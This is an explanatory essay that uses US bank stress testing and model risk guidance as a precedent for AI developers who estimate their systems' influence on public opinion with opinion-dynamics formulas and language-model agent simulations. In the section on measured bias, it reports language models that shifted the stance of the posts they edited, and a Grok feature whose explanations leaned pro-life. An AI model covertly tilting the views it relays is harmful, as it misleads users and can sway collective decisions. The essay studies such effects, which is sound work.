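# Bank stress testing and model risk management as precedents for scenario-based evidence about AI risk

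## Background: bank capital, stress tests and simulated populations

A bank stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a specified hypothetical disaster, such as a deep recession in which house prices collapse. Supervisors in the United States, Britain and elsewhere use these estimates when deciding how much capital big banks must keep to absorb losses. Because the long calculations behind the estimates may be wrong, banks also practise model risk management, which covers how far they should trust their own calculations and who may challenge them.

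AI developers face a similar difficulty. Some of the harms feared from AI systems, such as a slow shift in public opinion, cannot be observed before release, so a developer may try to estimate them by simulating a population. Bank supervisors have been making decisions based on hypothetical disasters since 2009, and anyone new to this method can learn at least as much from their mistakes as from their rules.

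### What capital is for

A bank takes deposits, borrows, and lends the money out. Its loans and securities are its assets, and what it owes to depositors and other creditors are its liabilities. Capital is the difference, and it belongs to the shareholders. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans and owes $92, so its capital is $8. If borrowers default on $5 of the loans, capital falls to $3 and the bank can still pay every depositor. If they default on $10, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that nobody can demand back, not cash in a vault, although banks are often said to "hold" it.

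Without regulation, banks would hold too little capital. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for the US Congress, gives two reasons. Deposit insurance gives most depositors little reason to check whether their bank is sound, and a bank does not pay for the damage its failure does to others. Capital also costs a bank more than deposits or debt. There is also a case against requiring too much capital, because a bank funded entirely by its shareholders could never fail but might lend very little.

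A supervisor is a public authority that sets and enforces minimum capital requirements. In the United States, three federal agencies share this work: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They write the capital rules, mostly in line with international agreements, send examiners to inspect banks' books, and can order a bank to change its practices.

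Their main measure is the capital ratio, which is a bank's loss-absorbing shareholder funds (common equity tier 1) divided by its risk-weighted assets. Riskier kinds of assets get higher weights. A US Treasury bond has a weight of zero, most first mortgages 50 percent and most corporate loans 100 percent, so $100 of mortgages adds $50 to risk-weighted assets. The minimum ratio is 4.5 percent. A bank that falls below it may not pay dividends and has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital.

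Banks also hold a buffer above the minimum, normally equal to at least 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains that the minimum allows a bank to fail in an orderly way at no cost to taxpayers, while the buffer lets it absorb losses in bad times and keep lending.

### Why the numbers come from quantitative models

Early capital rules were crude. According to the Congressional Research Service, they depended first on the population of a bank's city, then on the bank's deposits, then on its total assets, and only later on assets weighted by risk. Anyone could check the older measures by counting, but risk has to be estimated because it concerns losses that have not happened yet. Estimating it requires a quantitative model, meaning a method that turns data and assumptions into numerical estimates. By 2011 banks were using such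 models for many purposes, and the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) listed business strategy, the valuation of investments, stress testing, capital adequacy and public disclosures among them.

The financial crisis gave supervisors their own reason to run stress tests. In a speech titled *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury in 2009, recalled that large banks in late 2008 could not credibly say how much they stood to lose on mortgages, and investors assumed the worst. Capital ratios calculated from current values were little help because investors were worried about the next year's losses. They wanted an estimate of those losses from someone other than the banks.

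The same crisis showed how badly estimates of risk can fail. Before 2008, banks bought large amounts of highly rated mortgage-backed securities, partly because these paid more than other assets with the same risk weight. The weight was too low, and the losses were far larger than expected. An error like this can stay in the rules for years because risks often become apparent only in a downturn. Regulators therefore also impose a minimum leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets. This measure is crude because it ignores the risk weights, but it still works when they are wrong.

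### Three practices that are easy to confuse

Stress tests, internal models and guidance on model risk differ in who does the calculations and in what the results affect. Outsiders tend to confuse them because all three involve banks and quantitative models.

In the supervisor's stress test, the Federal Reserve writes a hypothetical scenario, collects detailed data from banks with more than $100 billion in assets and projects each bank's losses, mostly with quantitative models that the Fed built. Since 2020 the results have helped set each bank's stress capital buffer, an extra amount of capital the bank must hold. The largest banks also run their own stress tests, and supervisors use those projections mainly to assess the banks' planning.

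An internal model, by contrast, is a quantitative model that a bank builds and uses to calculate its own capital requirement. Most US banks don't need one because they take their risk weights from a table in the regulations. The nine largest must also use the "advanced approaches", more complex methods that use the bank's own estimates of risk. These banks therefore help determine their own capital requirements, which they would usually prefer to be low. In March 2026, US regulators proposed replacing the advanced approaches and keeping internal models only for market risk, the risk of losses from price movements. The Congressional Research Service still listed this as a proposal in July.

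Guidance on model risk management describes sound practice for building, checking and supervising the quantitative models that a bank relies on, whatever their purpose. It sets no capital figure. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even a sound quantitative model with accurate outputs can carry high model risk if people misapply it. Similarly, a simulation that is good enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot may be useless for showing that either is safe.

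### From 2009 to 2026

American bank stress testing began in the spring of 2009, when supervisors improvised an emergency test of 19 large institutions and told 10 of them to raise a total of $75 billion. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress tests a legal requirement, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve carried out the first of its annual reviews of banks' capital plans. In April 2011 it issued its guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, jointly with the Comptroller of the Currency. The Federal Reserve introduced the stress capital buffer in 2020. Bank trade associations sued in December 2024, complaining that the tests were opaque.

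On 17 April 2026, SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7. The new text is shorter and less strict, is not enforceable, and does not cover generative or agentic AI. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that all 32 banks in that year's test had stayed above their minimum capital ratios despite more than $708 billion of hypothetical losses. The result did not change any bank's capital requirement, because the Board had decided to keep the existing requirements until 2027, by which time the public would have had a chance to comment on the test's quantitative models.

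On 30 September the Federal Reserve Board finalized an overhaul of its stress test. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Board voted six to one for two main changes. It will seek public comment on its scenarios and quantitative models every year, and it will average each bank's results over two years. Barr voted against. The averaging starts in 2028, according to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bankers and their supervisors still disagree about how stress testing should work, which matters to anyone using it as a precedent.

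### Why influence on opinion is hard to assess

A bank failure happens at an identifiable time, as do many of the harms that AI developers test for. If a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, it does so in a particular conversation, where a refusal, a filter or an alert employee could stop it.

Influence on opinion has no such point. For example, a chatbot might lean slightly to one side on rent control. Someone who asks about the subject reads a reasonable case for that side and comes away a little more inclined to agree with it. Nothing in the transcript breaks a rule, and the person may have been glad of the answer. Yet ten million such conversations could decide a referendum. Any harm would lie in their combined effect, so someone reviewing the conversations one at a time would not find it.

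Measuring the total effect after release is hardly easier, because opinion moves for many reasons at once and nobody can observe what the public would have thought without the chatbot. An experiment with a few thousand volunteers can show how a conversation affects the person who had it, but it shows much less about what happens when that person later argues with family, or when the exposure lasts for years. An experiment on a whole country would show more, but the experimenters would have to cause the harm to measure it.

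A social simulation is a computer model of many interacting people. Simple rules or language models may determine how the simulated people behave. The approach is appealing because the developer can run the same population with and without the AI system and compare the outcomes. The simulation would probably count as a quantitative model under the broad definition in the 2011 banking guidance, since it turns data and assumptions into a numerical estimate.

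### Safety cases and risk thresholds

A developer would most likely present such an estimate in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives, or what must be true for the system to be safe enough; the arguments that these objectives are met; the evidence for those arguments; and the scope, or the conditions under which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case that it is safe. Ideally, an independent reviewer examines the case before it goes to whoever decides on release.

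A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk or capability at which a developer must act, for example by restricting release. Buhl and colleagues give an illustration in which the risk becomes unacceptable once a system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. In 2024, developers' own safety policies mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead, presumably because it is easier to test what a system can do than to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. The argument that goes with a capability threshold is an "inability argument", which is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

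Changes in opinion are hard to fit into this scheme. Buhl and colleagues include serious disruption of the social and political order in their definition of catastrophic risk, but their worked example counts deaths, and there is no obvious equivalent for a change of mind. In its 2024 post *Safety cases at AISI*, however, the UK government's AI Security Institute said it expected safety cases to include "sociotechnical evidence" about potential harms and the setting in which people use a system. A social simulation could plausibly qualify as such evidence.

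There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. Practitioners in other industries mostly think they do, but critics say they can create a false sense of assurance. A precise-looking number from a simulation could easily add to that false assurance.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer simulates a population that is evenly split on some policy. Its AI system always argues for the same side, and by the end opinion has shifted 4.5 percentage points toward that side. The developer reports that the shift is below its own limit of 5 points and wants to cite the result in a safety case as evidence that the AI system is safe to release.

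This is an inability argument. The developer reasons that even a system that always argues for one side cannot shift public opinion by as much as 5 points. The argument deserves consideration, because assuming that a chatbot is always one-sided is fairly harsh, and a developer that runs such a simulation and publishes the figure has done more than one that runs no simulation.

A bank examiner would probably still be uneasy. In a supervisor's stress test, someone other than the bank writes the scenario and does most of the calculating. Here the developer wrote the scenario, built the simulation, ran it and chose the limit, so although the exercise looks like a stress test, it is closer to a bank using an internal model. There is also very little room for error. If the true shift in the example is just over half a point larger than the simulated one, the developer has released an AI system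 that exceeds the limit. By contrast, a bank that projects somewhat too little in losses ends up with a buffer that is somewhat too thin, and the leverage ratio may make up the difference.

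## How a simulation of AI influence produces an estimate

The 4.5-point shift in the invented example comes from a formula simple enough to work through on a pocket calculator. Researchers have used it since 1990 to study how people in a group change one another's minds, and an AI system can be added as another participant. A developer could instead have language models play the people, who would then behave in more varied ways, but the calculation would be much less transparent.

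### Opinion as a weighted average

The formula is the work of Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. It represents each person's opinion on a question as a number from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favor). Time passes in rounds, and in every round each person i forms a new opinion:

`x_i(t+1) = s·Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1−s)·x_i(0)`

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and x_i(0) is their starting opinion. The weight w_ij is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1, so the sum is the weighted average opinion of the people they listen to. The number s, also between 0 and 1, is their susceptibility. At s = 0.5, people give equal weight to what they hear now and their starting opinion.

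Each person's starting opinion keeps influencing their views throughout the simulation unless s = 1, in which case everyone just averages their neighbors' views. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the starting opinion as innate and private, as distinct from the expressed opinion that other people hear.

The formula has more evidence behind it than most of its rivals. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a 2017 judgment by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that no other framework of this kind had been tested in a consistent series of experiments with people. But Friedkin is not a neutral judge, and the experiments cited date from 2016 or earlier, so none of the groups included a modern chatbot.

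### Adding the AI system

Now suppose an AI system always argues for one side, so that its opinion stays at 1, and that it gets a share a of everyone's attention. Other people get the remaining 1 − a. The update becomes:

`x_i(t+1) = s·[(1−a)·Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + a·1] + (1−s)·x_i(0)`

If everyone starts at the same opinion x0, they all move together and the subscripts can go. Opinion comes to rest when another round no longer changes it. Setting the old and new values equal and solving for x gives:

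`x = (s·a + (1−s)·x0) / (1 − s(1−a))`

The developer in the example used s = 0.5, a = 0.1 and x0 = 0.50. The numerator is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 and the denominator is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Dividing them gives 0.545, so opinion has moved 4.5 points toward the AI system's side.

In the first round, average opinion rises only from 0.50 to 0.525, because only the AI system's view differs from the rest. In the second round, people also hear one another's slightly changed views, and the average reaches 0.536. It reaches 0.541 after the third round and then rises slowly to 0.545. Nearly half of the final shift therefore comes from people influencing each other, an effect that experiments on single conversations do not measure.

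The anchor keeps the shift small. With s = 1, the formula gives x = 1 for any a above zero, so the whole population ends up agreeing completely with the AI system however little attention it gets. Nobody believes real people behave this way, but this case shows that a reassuring result depends heavily on the assumption that people never fully give up their first opinion.

The 4.5 points measure the change in average opinion, and a vote could come out quite differently. Suppose half the population starts at 0 and half at 1, and everyone listens to everyone equally. Without the AI system, the two groups settle at 0.25 and 0.75. With it, they settle at about 0.30 and 0.80. The average has risen by the same 4.5 points, but nobody has crossed the middle, so a referendum would still be a tie. In the population where everyone started at 0.50, everyone now leans slightly toward the AI system's side,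 and that side could win every vote. A limit of 5 points therefore means little unless the developer says whether it is meant to prevent shifts in average opinion or changes in the results of votes.

The developer also needs values for s and a, which are assumptions in the example. Experiments with people are the obvious source, but Velez and Nikolovski (2026) argue in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot in ordinary use cannot force anyone to sit through an argument.

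### Putting a measured bias into a real network

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, replaced some of the assumptions with measurements. They studied AI features that polish people's social media posts, such as one LinkedIn offered for more than two years. They gave nine language models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the meaning, and scored each text's stance from 0 to 1 before and after. All nine models shifted the opinions expressed in particular directions. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, moved the posts it improved toward "in favor" on every topic in that test except atheism.

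The researchers then modify the Friedkin–Johnsen formula so that people see each other's edited posts instead of the originals. If the editing moves every opinion the same fraction of the way toward the same point, the AI system acts as what they call an "invisible neighbor" of everyone in the network. When that fraction is one tenth, the point is 1, and the other values come from the example, their equation also gives 0.545.

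For a more realistic simulation, the researchers used part of the Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections, and the editing pattern they had measured in Gemma. They ran the simulation 20 times with different random draws, for 100 rounds each time. When 60 percent of users had the AI system edit their posts about abortion, average opinion always moved in the direction of the editing bias. In the most extreme case, the long-run shift was 8.9 times the average change that the editing made to users' starting opinions.

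The network and the editing bias behind that figure are real, but the researchers chose the users' stubbornness and starting opinions themselves, drawing them at random from bell-shaped distributions. The simulation therefore shows that a network can multiply a small bias if people behave as the formula assumes, but it does not test whether Twitter users behave that way.

The same team found that a developer cannot assume the AI system's leaning is constant either. They ran 78 posts about abortion through a copy of X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses the chatbot Grok, and found that its explanations leaned pro-life. The bias came mainly from one of the four guidelines in X's instructions, which asked for answers "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. A simulation run before such an instruction was added would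 therefore have tested a different product from the one on sale.

### People played by language models

The formula leaves out what people are discussing, so it treats rent control the same as vaccination and a good argument the same as a bad one. Simulated people played by language models can at least respond to what an argument says. Researchers usually call these simulated people agents, and building a population of them takes several steps.

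Each agent first needs a profile. The simplest profile is a line of demographic facts in the prompt, such as "a 40-year-old Hispanic man", followed by a question to answer as that person would. Richer profiles include a self-written description, hundreds of survey answers or the full transcript of an interview.

The agents then need a way to interact. *Generative Agents* (2023), the paper that made the approach popular, put its agents in a simulated town called Smallville. A program kept a record of each agent's experiences and gave the relevant parts to the language model, which wrote the agent's plans, reflections and conversation. A simulated social network works similarly. An agent sees a post, the language model writes a reply in character, and the program adds the exchange to the record of each agent that saw it.

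In the run that includes the AI system, the agents can consult it too. The program asks every agent a survey question before and after the run and averages the answers. Because language models' answers vary, the developer has to repeat the runs with and without the AI system many times. In Smallville, the researchers interviewed their agents, and 100 people compared the answers for believability. That is a weak test for a forecast, though a fair one for a video game character.

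Agents in such a population exchange opinions as text, which can change the opinions along the way. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, Llama models shifted them all downward, and Claude amplified mainly the negative ones. When agents only averaged the opinions they received, lopsided errors built up until the population agreed confidently on the wrong answer. Agents with a Friedkin–Johnsen anchor stayed much closer to the right one. The paper proposes a hybrid in which an explicit rule updates each agent's numerical opinion and the language model only writes the messages.

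A simulated population can drift even without a persuader. A comparison run without the AI system would catch some of this drift, but not all of it if the distortion is worse for the kind of text the AI system writes. Small wording choices in the profiles also matter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single word in a personality description can fundamentally change how an agent acts.

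### How closely simulated people match real ones

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test, in which an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for two hours each about their life stories and views on society. A language model then answered survey questions as each of them. People do not always answer consistently, so the researchers asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later as a benchmark. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the original simulations predicted people's answers 85 percent as well as the people's own earlier answers did.

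Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 and stricter comparisons. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, they got these results:

| How the answer was produced | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone (the most common one) | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
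| Agent with interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller language model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The agents with rich profiles come fairly close to the human benchmark. The cheaper and more common agents, which have only demographic facts, barely beat a method that ignores individuals. A developer who reports a simulation of "a representative population" could mean either kind.

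Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much worse results from profiles that were also rich. They built each "digital twin" from one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies, with 164 measured outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only 0.20. On the study's accuracy scale, random answers scored 0.63, a language model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.73, and the twins scored 0.75. The twins estimated the whole group's average answer about as well as a sample of ten real people.

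The errors were also systematic. The twins' answers were less varied than the humans' on 94 percent of the outcomes. The twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes and for people away from the political center, and correlations were lower on political questions than on others. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but the choice of language model does not seem to explain them, since GPT-4.1 did best overall when the team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro. The accuracy figures are not directly comparable with Park and colleagues', because Park and colleagues counted exact matches on the survey, while Peng and colleagues measured how close each answer came. The choice of questions probably matters too, since many of Peng and colleagues' questions were new, while the General Social Survey is famous and widely discussed in the text used to train language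 models.

The results look better for totals, which may matter more to a developer than individuals do. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured the share of answers that would have to move to a different option for the simulated and real results to match. On survey questions held back from training, the share was 4.5 percent for the specialized system and 5.1 percent for an ordinary statistical calculation from demographic data. On a separate set of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 3.3 percent compared with the specialized system's 4.7 percent.

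Pollsters have also tested whether AI can stand in for human respondents. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, recall that the survey firm Verasight's first test came within four points on frequently asked political questions but had many errors for subgroups. After four experiments, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) answered the title question of *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* with "Not in any way we've tried." Verasight's business is surveying humans, so it has an interest in that answer. Gallup, which also surveys humans, has built agents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel and is still checking them against real data. It will consider broader uses only if the evidence supports them.

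Even the good results leave errors of three to five points, about as large as the shift in the example and several times the half-point between that shift and the developer's limit. These errors are less serious than they look, because the developer subtracts one run from the other. If a simulated population is four points too favorable to rent control both with and without the AI system, the subtraction removes the error. The simulation does have to be right about how much the agents change when someone tries to persuade them.

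### Do the agents change their minds as people do?

The most encouraging evidence on this point is a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and others, which Anthis and colleagues describe as the largest test to date. It covered 70 preregistered experiments on representative US samples, and GPT-4 predicted 91 percent of the variation in the experiments' average effects after an adjustment for measurement error. Predicting experimental effects is much closer to what a developer needs than matching survey answers.

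A simulation can correctly predict which of two messages will work better and still be wrong about how well either works. Park and colleagues list inflated experimental effects among eight known distortions in simulations built from demographic facts. Their richest profiles removed about 46 percent of the inflation, with an uncertainty range of 27 to 73 percent. Language models may also be too easy to influence because their developers train them to please users. Anthis and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 is more trusting than humans and becomes even more so when instructed to. In a simulation of Reddit, agents tended to follow the first vote on a comment, as people do, but more strongly.

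A developer might not mind agents that give in too easily, since they would make the simulation overestimate the real shift. But the agents' lack of variety could make the estimate too low, if most of an AI system's real influence falls on a small group of unusually receptive users and the simulated population contains hardly anyone like them. Nobody knows which error is larger, and it may well differ from topic to topic.

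People tend to stick with whatever option someone has preselected for them. Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed this effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but did not show it in a new version, probably because the language model's training data included descriptions of the classic one. A developer who checks a simulation against well-known persuasion studies could overestimate the simulation's accuracy for the same reason.

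### The dispute over validation

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue that these difficulties are fundamental to the method. Social scientists complained for decades that rule-based simulations reflected their makers' assumptions and that nobody could check them against the real world. Language models make the agents more lifelike, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that they may also make the simulations harder to check, because the models are opaque, give different answers from run to run, and have cultural biases.

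Their evidence is a review of studies in the field. An earlier version, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), examined 35 studies with interacting agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behavior seemed believable to the researchers, to paid online workers or to another language model. None of the 35 adequately analyzed how the results changed with the assumptions, and most drew their conclusions from a single run.

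Comparing a simulation with real data helps validate it only if the comparison covers the behavior that matters to the result. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a simulated social network meant to show how a ranking algorithm affects users. Researchers often check whether the agents' posts resemble real posts, but the relevant behavior is how and when users react to one another. A developer estimating AI influence could make the same mistake by showing only that its agents talk like voters.

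Larooij and Törnberg see two ways to make a simulation trustworthy. It can match the world closely, which takes a lot of data, or it can be so simple that everyone sees why it gives the result it does. The Friedkin–Johnsen formula is simple in this way. It can explain how a chatbot's influence might spread, and anyone who doubts the 4.5 points can see exactly which assumptions to question. Simulations that use a population of language models lack that simplicity, and so far they have not been shown to match the world closely enough to make up for it.

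Anthis and colleagues accept most of the facts but are more hopeful. They list five problems: too little diversity, bias in portraying particular groups, a tendency toward answers that please the user, humanlike answers produced by processes unlike human thinking, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They think all five are tractable, partly because most studies have tried only a few of the available improvements. Park and colleagues' revision lends some support to this view. For the typical distortion, combining interviews with survey answers closed about half of the gap between simulated and real people, and training a language model for the task closed more than two thirds. Neither approach reduced the agents' tendency to play economic games too rationally.

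The two camps agree more about present uses than their papers' titles suggest. Anthis and colleagues recommend using simulations now for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. A developer claiming that its AI system stays under a limit is instead worried about missing a real effect.

### What developers have published

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a simulation that estimates how far its own system would move public opinion. Google DeepMind has published Concordia, a toolkit for building populations of language-model agents. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) presents it partly as a laboratory where social scientists can explore what would happen under different conditions. A developer could use Concordia to build an influence estimate.

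The closest example is a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory had ten AI systems from other companies try to persuade a voter played by a language model, and they changed its vote in 65 to 94 percent of attempts. The laboratory used the tests to compare the systems' persuasiveness and to develop a training method that makes language models harder to persuade. On two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the method cut the average opinion shift by 62 and 49 percent.

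These were one-to-one conversations, and the simulated voter had no friends to argue with afterward, so the results don't estimate the effect on a population. They are also a poor guide to human voters because, as Liu and colleagues note, language models systematically tend to comply, since their training rewards catering to the user. The ranking of the persuaders is shaky too. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 was the most successful of the ten at changing votes but came last in a companion test of changing attitudes.

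## How an adverse scenario is written

The developer in the invented example got its 4.5 points by assuming fairly ordinary conditions, such as an AI system with only a tenth of everyone's attention. A stress test assumes bad conditions, so somebody has to decide how bad they should be, and a bank would usually prefer mild ones. The Federal Reserve has published rules for that decision since 2013.

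### Unemployment comes first

The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) contains the rules behind the 2026 test. The Fed designs its "severely adverse" scenario to resemble a severe postwar U.S. recession. It starts with unemployment, which it considers the best single summary of a bad economy, and makes most of the other figures consistent with it.

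Under the Fed's guide, the unemployment rate in the scenario rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters. If that leaves it below 10 percent, the Fed will in most cases set the peak at 10 percent. The size of the rise and the 10 percent level both come from the historical record. In the four severe recessions of the previous half-century, unemployment rose by 3 to 5 points, and in the latest three it peaked between 9 and 11 percent.

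In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), unemployment climbs nearly 5.5 points to a peak of 10 percent in the third quarter of 2027. The 10 percent floor determined that peak, because the rate was 4.5 percent at the end of 2025 and even a 5-point rise would have brought it only to 9.5 percent.

The floor makes the test harsher in good times, when risks build up at banks and a booming economy hides them. The Fed also wants to avoid a test that becomes harsher during a recession and pushes banks to cut lending when borrowers most need it. Economists call this tendency to amplify booms and busts procyclicality.

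The Fed uses a separate guide for house prices because their historical link with unemployment is weak. It lowers the ratio of house prices to income per person by 25 percent or to its low point after the 2008 crisis, whichever is the larger fall. Prices therefore drop more in the scenario when they start out higher relative to incomes.

### From one number to 28

The full scenario gives values for 28 variables in each of 13 quarters, from early 2026 to early 2029. Sixteen describe the US economy. The other twelve cover growth, inflation and exchange rates in the euro area, Britain, Japan and developing Asia.

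A small quantitative model calculates several of the US figures from the path of unemployment. It uses Okun's law, a long-observed link between unemployment and output, to get a 4.6 percent fall in GDP, and the Phillips curve, which links unemployment to inflation, to get a fall in inflation from 2.8 percent to 1 percent. It then sets interest rates using a Taylor rule, a formula for how a central bank responds to inflation and economic weakness. Each step is standard economics, but together they mean that a scenario starting with mass unemployment tends to end with very low interest rates.

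For other variables, the Federal Reserve's proposal *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) sets out ranges. The Fed already followed them for the 2026 scenario, choosing most values near the harshest third of each range. Under a formula, share prices fall by 50 percent plus half of the past year's gain, with the extra part capped at 10 percentage points. Shares rose 16 percent in 2025, so the fall in the scenario was 58 percent.

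| Variable | How the Fed chose it | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 3 to 5 points, or to 10% if that is higher | 4.5% to 10% |
| House prices | Ratio to income falls 25%, or to its post-2008 low if that is a larger fall | Down about 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Chosen from a range of 30% to 45% | Down 39% |
| Share prices | 50%, adjusted for the past year's change | Down about 58% |
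| Three-month Treasury rate | Calculated from unemployment and inflation | 3.7% to 0.1% |

### A separate shock for trading banks

Loans go bad over months or years, but a bank's trading positions can lose much of their value in a day. The Fed therefore adds a "global market shock", a long list of sudden changes in prices and interest rates, for the eight of the 32 banks in the 2026 test that have large trading operations. For ten banks, the scenario also includes the default of their largest trading counterparty.

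The Fed became more specific about these shocks over time. In 2009 and 2011 it told banks to apply the market movements of late 2008 and in some areas let them rely on their own experience of that period, and severity varied a good deal from bank to bank. For 2012 and 2013 it supplied more than 35,000 individual shocks. But the list alone isn't enough to judge how harsh a market shock is, because the effect depends on each bank's positions. For example, a bank that has bet against a currency makes money when the currency collapses.

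The market shock can also differ from the main scenario in its assumptions. *Final notice adopting the final 2026 stress test scenarios*, a memo by Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2026), describes a market shock in which investors expect persistently high inflation and higher commodity prices, whereas inflation falls in that year's main scenario. A bank with trading operations has to withstand both.

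### What public comment changed

The Fed published the proposed 2026 scenarios in October 2025 and received five comments. According to Aiken and colleagues, it made only two changes in response, both to the market shock. It reduced the shocks to some commodities and to agency pass-through securities, which are bonds that pass on the payments from a pool of home loans. One commenter could not reproduce the Fed's figures from the published documentation, so the Fed also released more detail on how it calculated them.

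The main scenario became slightly harsher between the proposal and the final version because of newer data. The fall in house prices went from 29 to 30 percent, and the fall in share prices went from 54 to 58 percent.

The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) also records objections that led to no changes. One commenter objected that share prices in the scenario would fall further and faster than they ever had. The Fed agreed that the drop exceeds those of 1973, 2001 and 2007–09, which were all between 46 and 48 percent, but replied that a scenario should be able to go beyond what has happened before.

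Another commenter had the opposite worry, that public comment would make scenarios repetitive and tie them to the past. The Fed's staff partly agree, writing that fixing the overall level of severity makes scenarios more predictable but "deemphasizes salient risks", meaning the particular dangers of the moment. In earlier years the Fed added such dangers by hand, including an oil price shock, a deep recession in the euro area and a sharp slowdown in China.

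### Why a scenario is not a forecast

The Fed repeatedly says that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its "baseline" scenario is close to what professional forecasters expect, and in the 2026 baseline, unemployment never goes above 4.6 percent. The Fed chose the severely adverse scenario for its severity and did not estimate how likely it is.

The Federal Reserve's 2019 policy statement considers a probabilistic approach, in which the Fed would pick a recession so bad that only 5 percent or 1 percent of possible outcomes are worse. The Fed decided against this partly because any such percentage depends on the quantitative model that produces it. It also thought people judge a recession by how bad it is and would find a percentile harder to grasp.

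A stress test therefore estimates what a bank would lose if the economy followed the scenario. Nobody has attached a probability to the $708 billion of hypothetical losses in the 2026 test, so the figure is neither the loss that the Fed expects nor a once-in-a-century loss. A good result also doesn't show that a bank could survive every milder recession. The Federal Reserve points out that a fall in long-term interest rates helps some banks and hurts others, since it squeezes lending margins but raises the value of the bonds that banks own.

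This limits what an AI developer could show with a stress test. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative risk threshold was a yearly probability, and no stress test can show that a system meets such a threshold. A stress test could support a conditional claim, for example that opinion would shift by less than 5 points even if people gave the AI system 30 percent of their attention. A 5-point limit is therefore incomplete unless it includes the conditions under which it applies.

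### Silicon Valley Bank and rising interest rates

A bank can also fail in a way that the scenario leaves out. Deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which had almost no risk of default but paid a low fixed rate.

In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began raising its policy rate from near zero, and by February 2023 the rate was above 4.5 percent. Old bonds with low rates lost value because buyers could get more from new ones. By the end of 2022 Silicon Valley Bank's unrealized losses were about as large as its shareholders' funds, though accounting rules kept most of them out of its capital ratio until it sold the bonds. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a bond sale. Depositors, most of whose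 money was above the insurance limit, withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve had never stress tested Silicon Valley Bank. A 2018 law exempted banks with less than $100 billion in assets from the tests, and banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion generally take part only every other year. Silicon Valley Bank had grown past $100 billion quickly and was still in a transition period, and its first test would have come in 2024.

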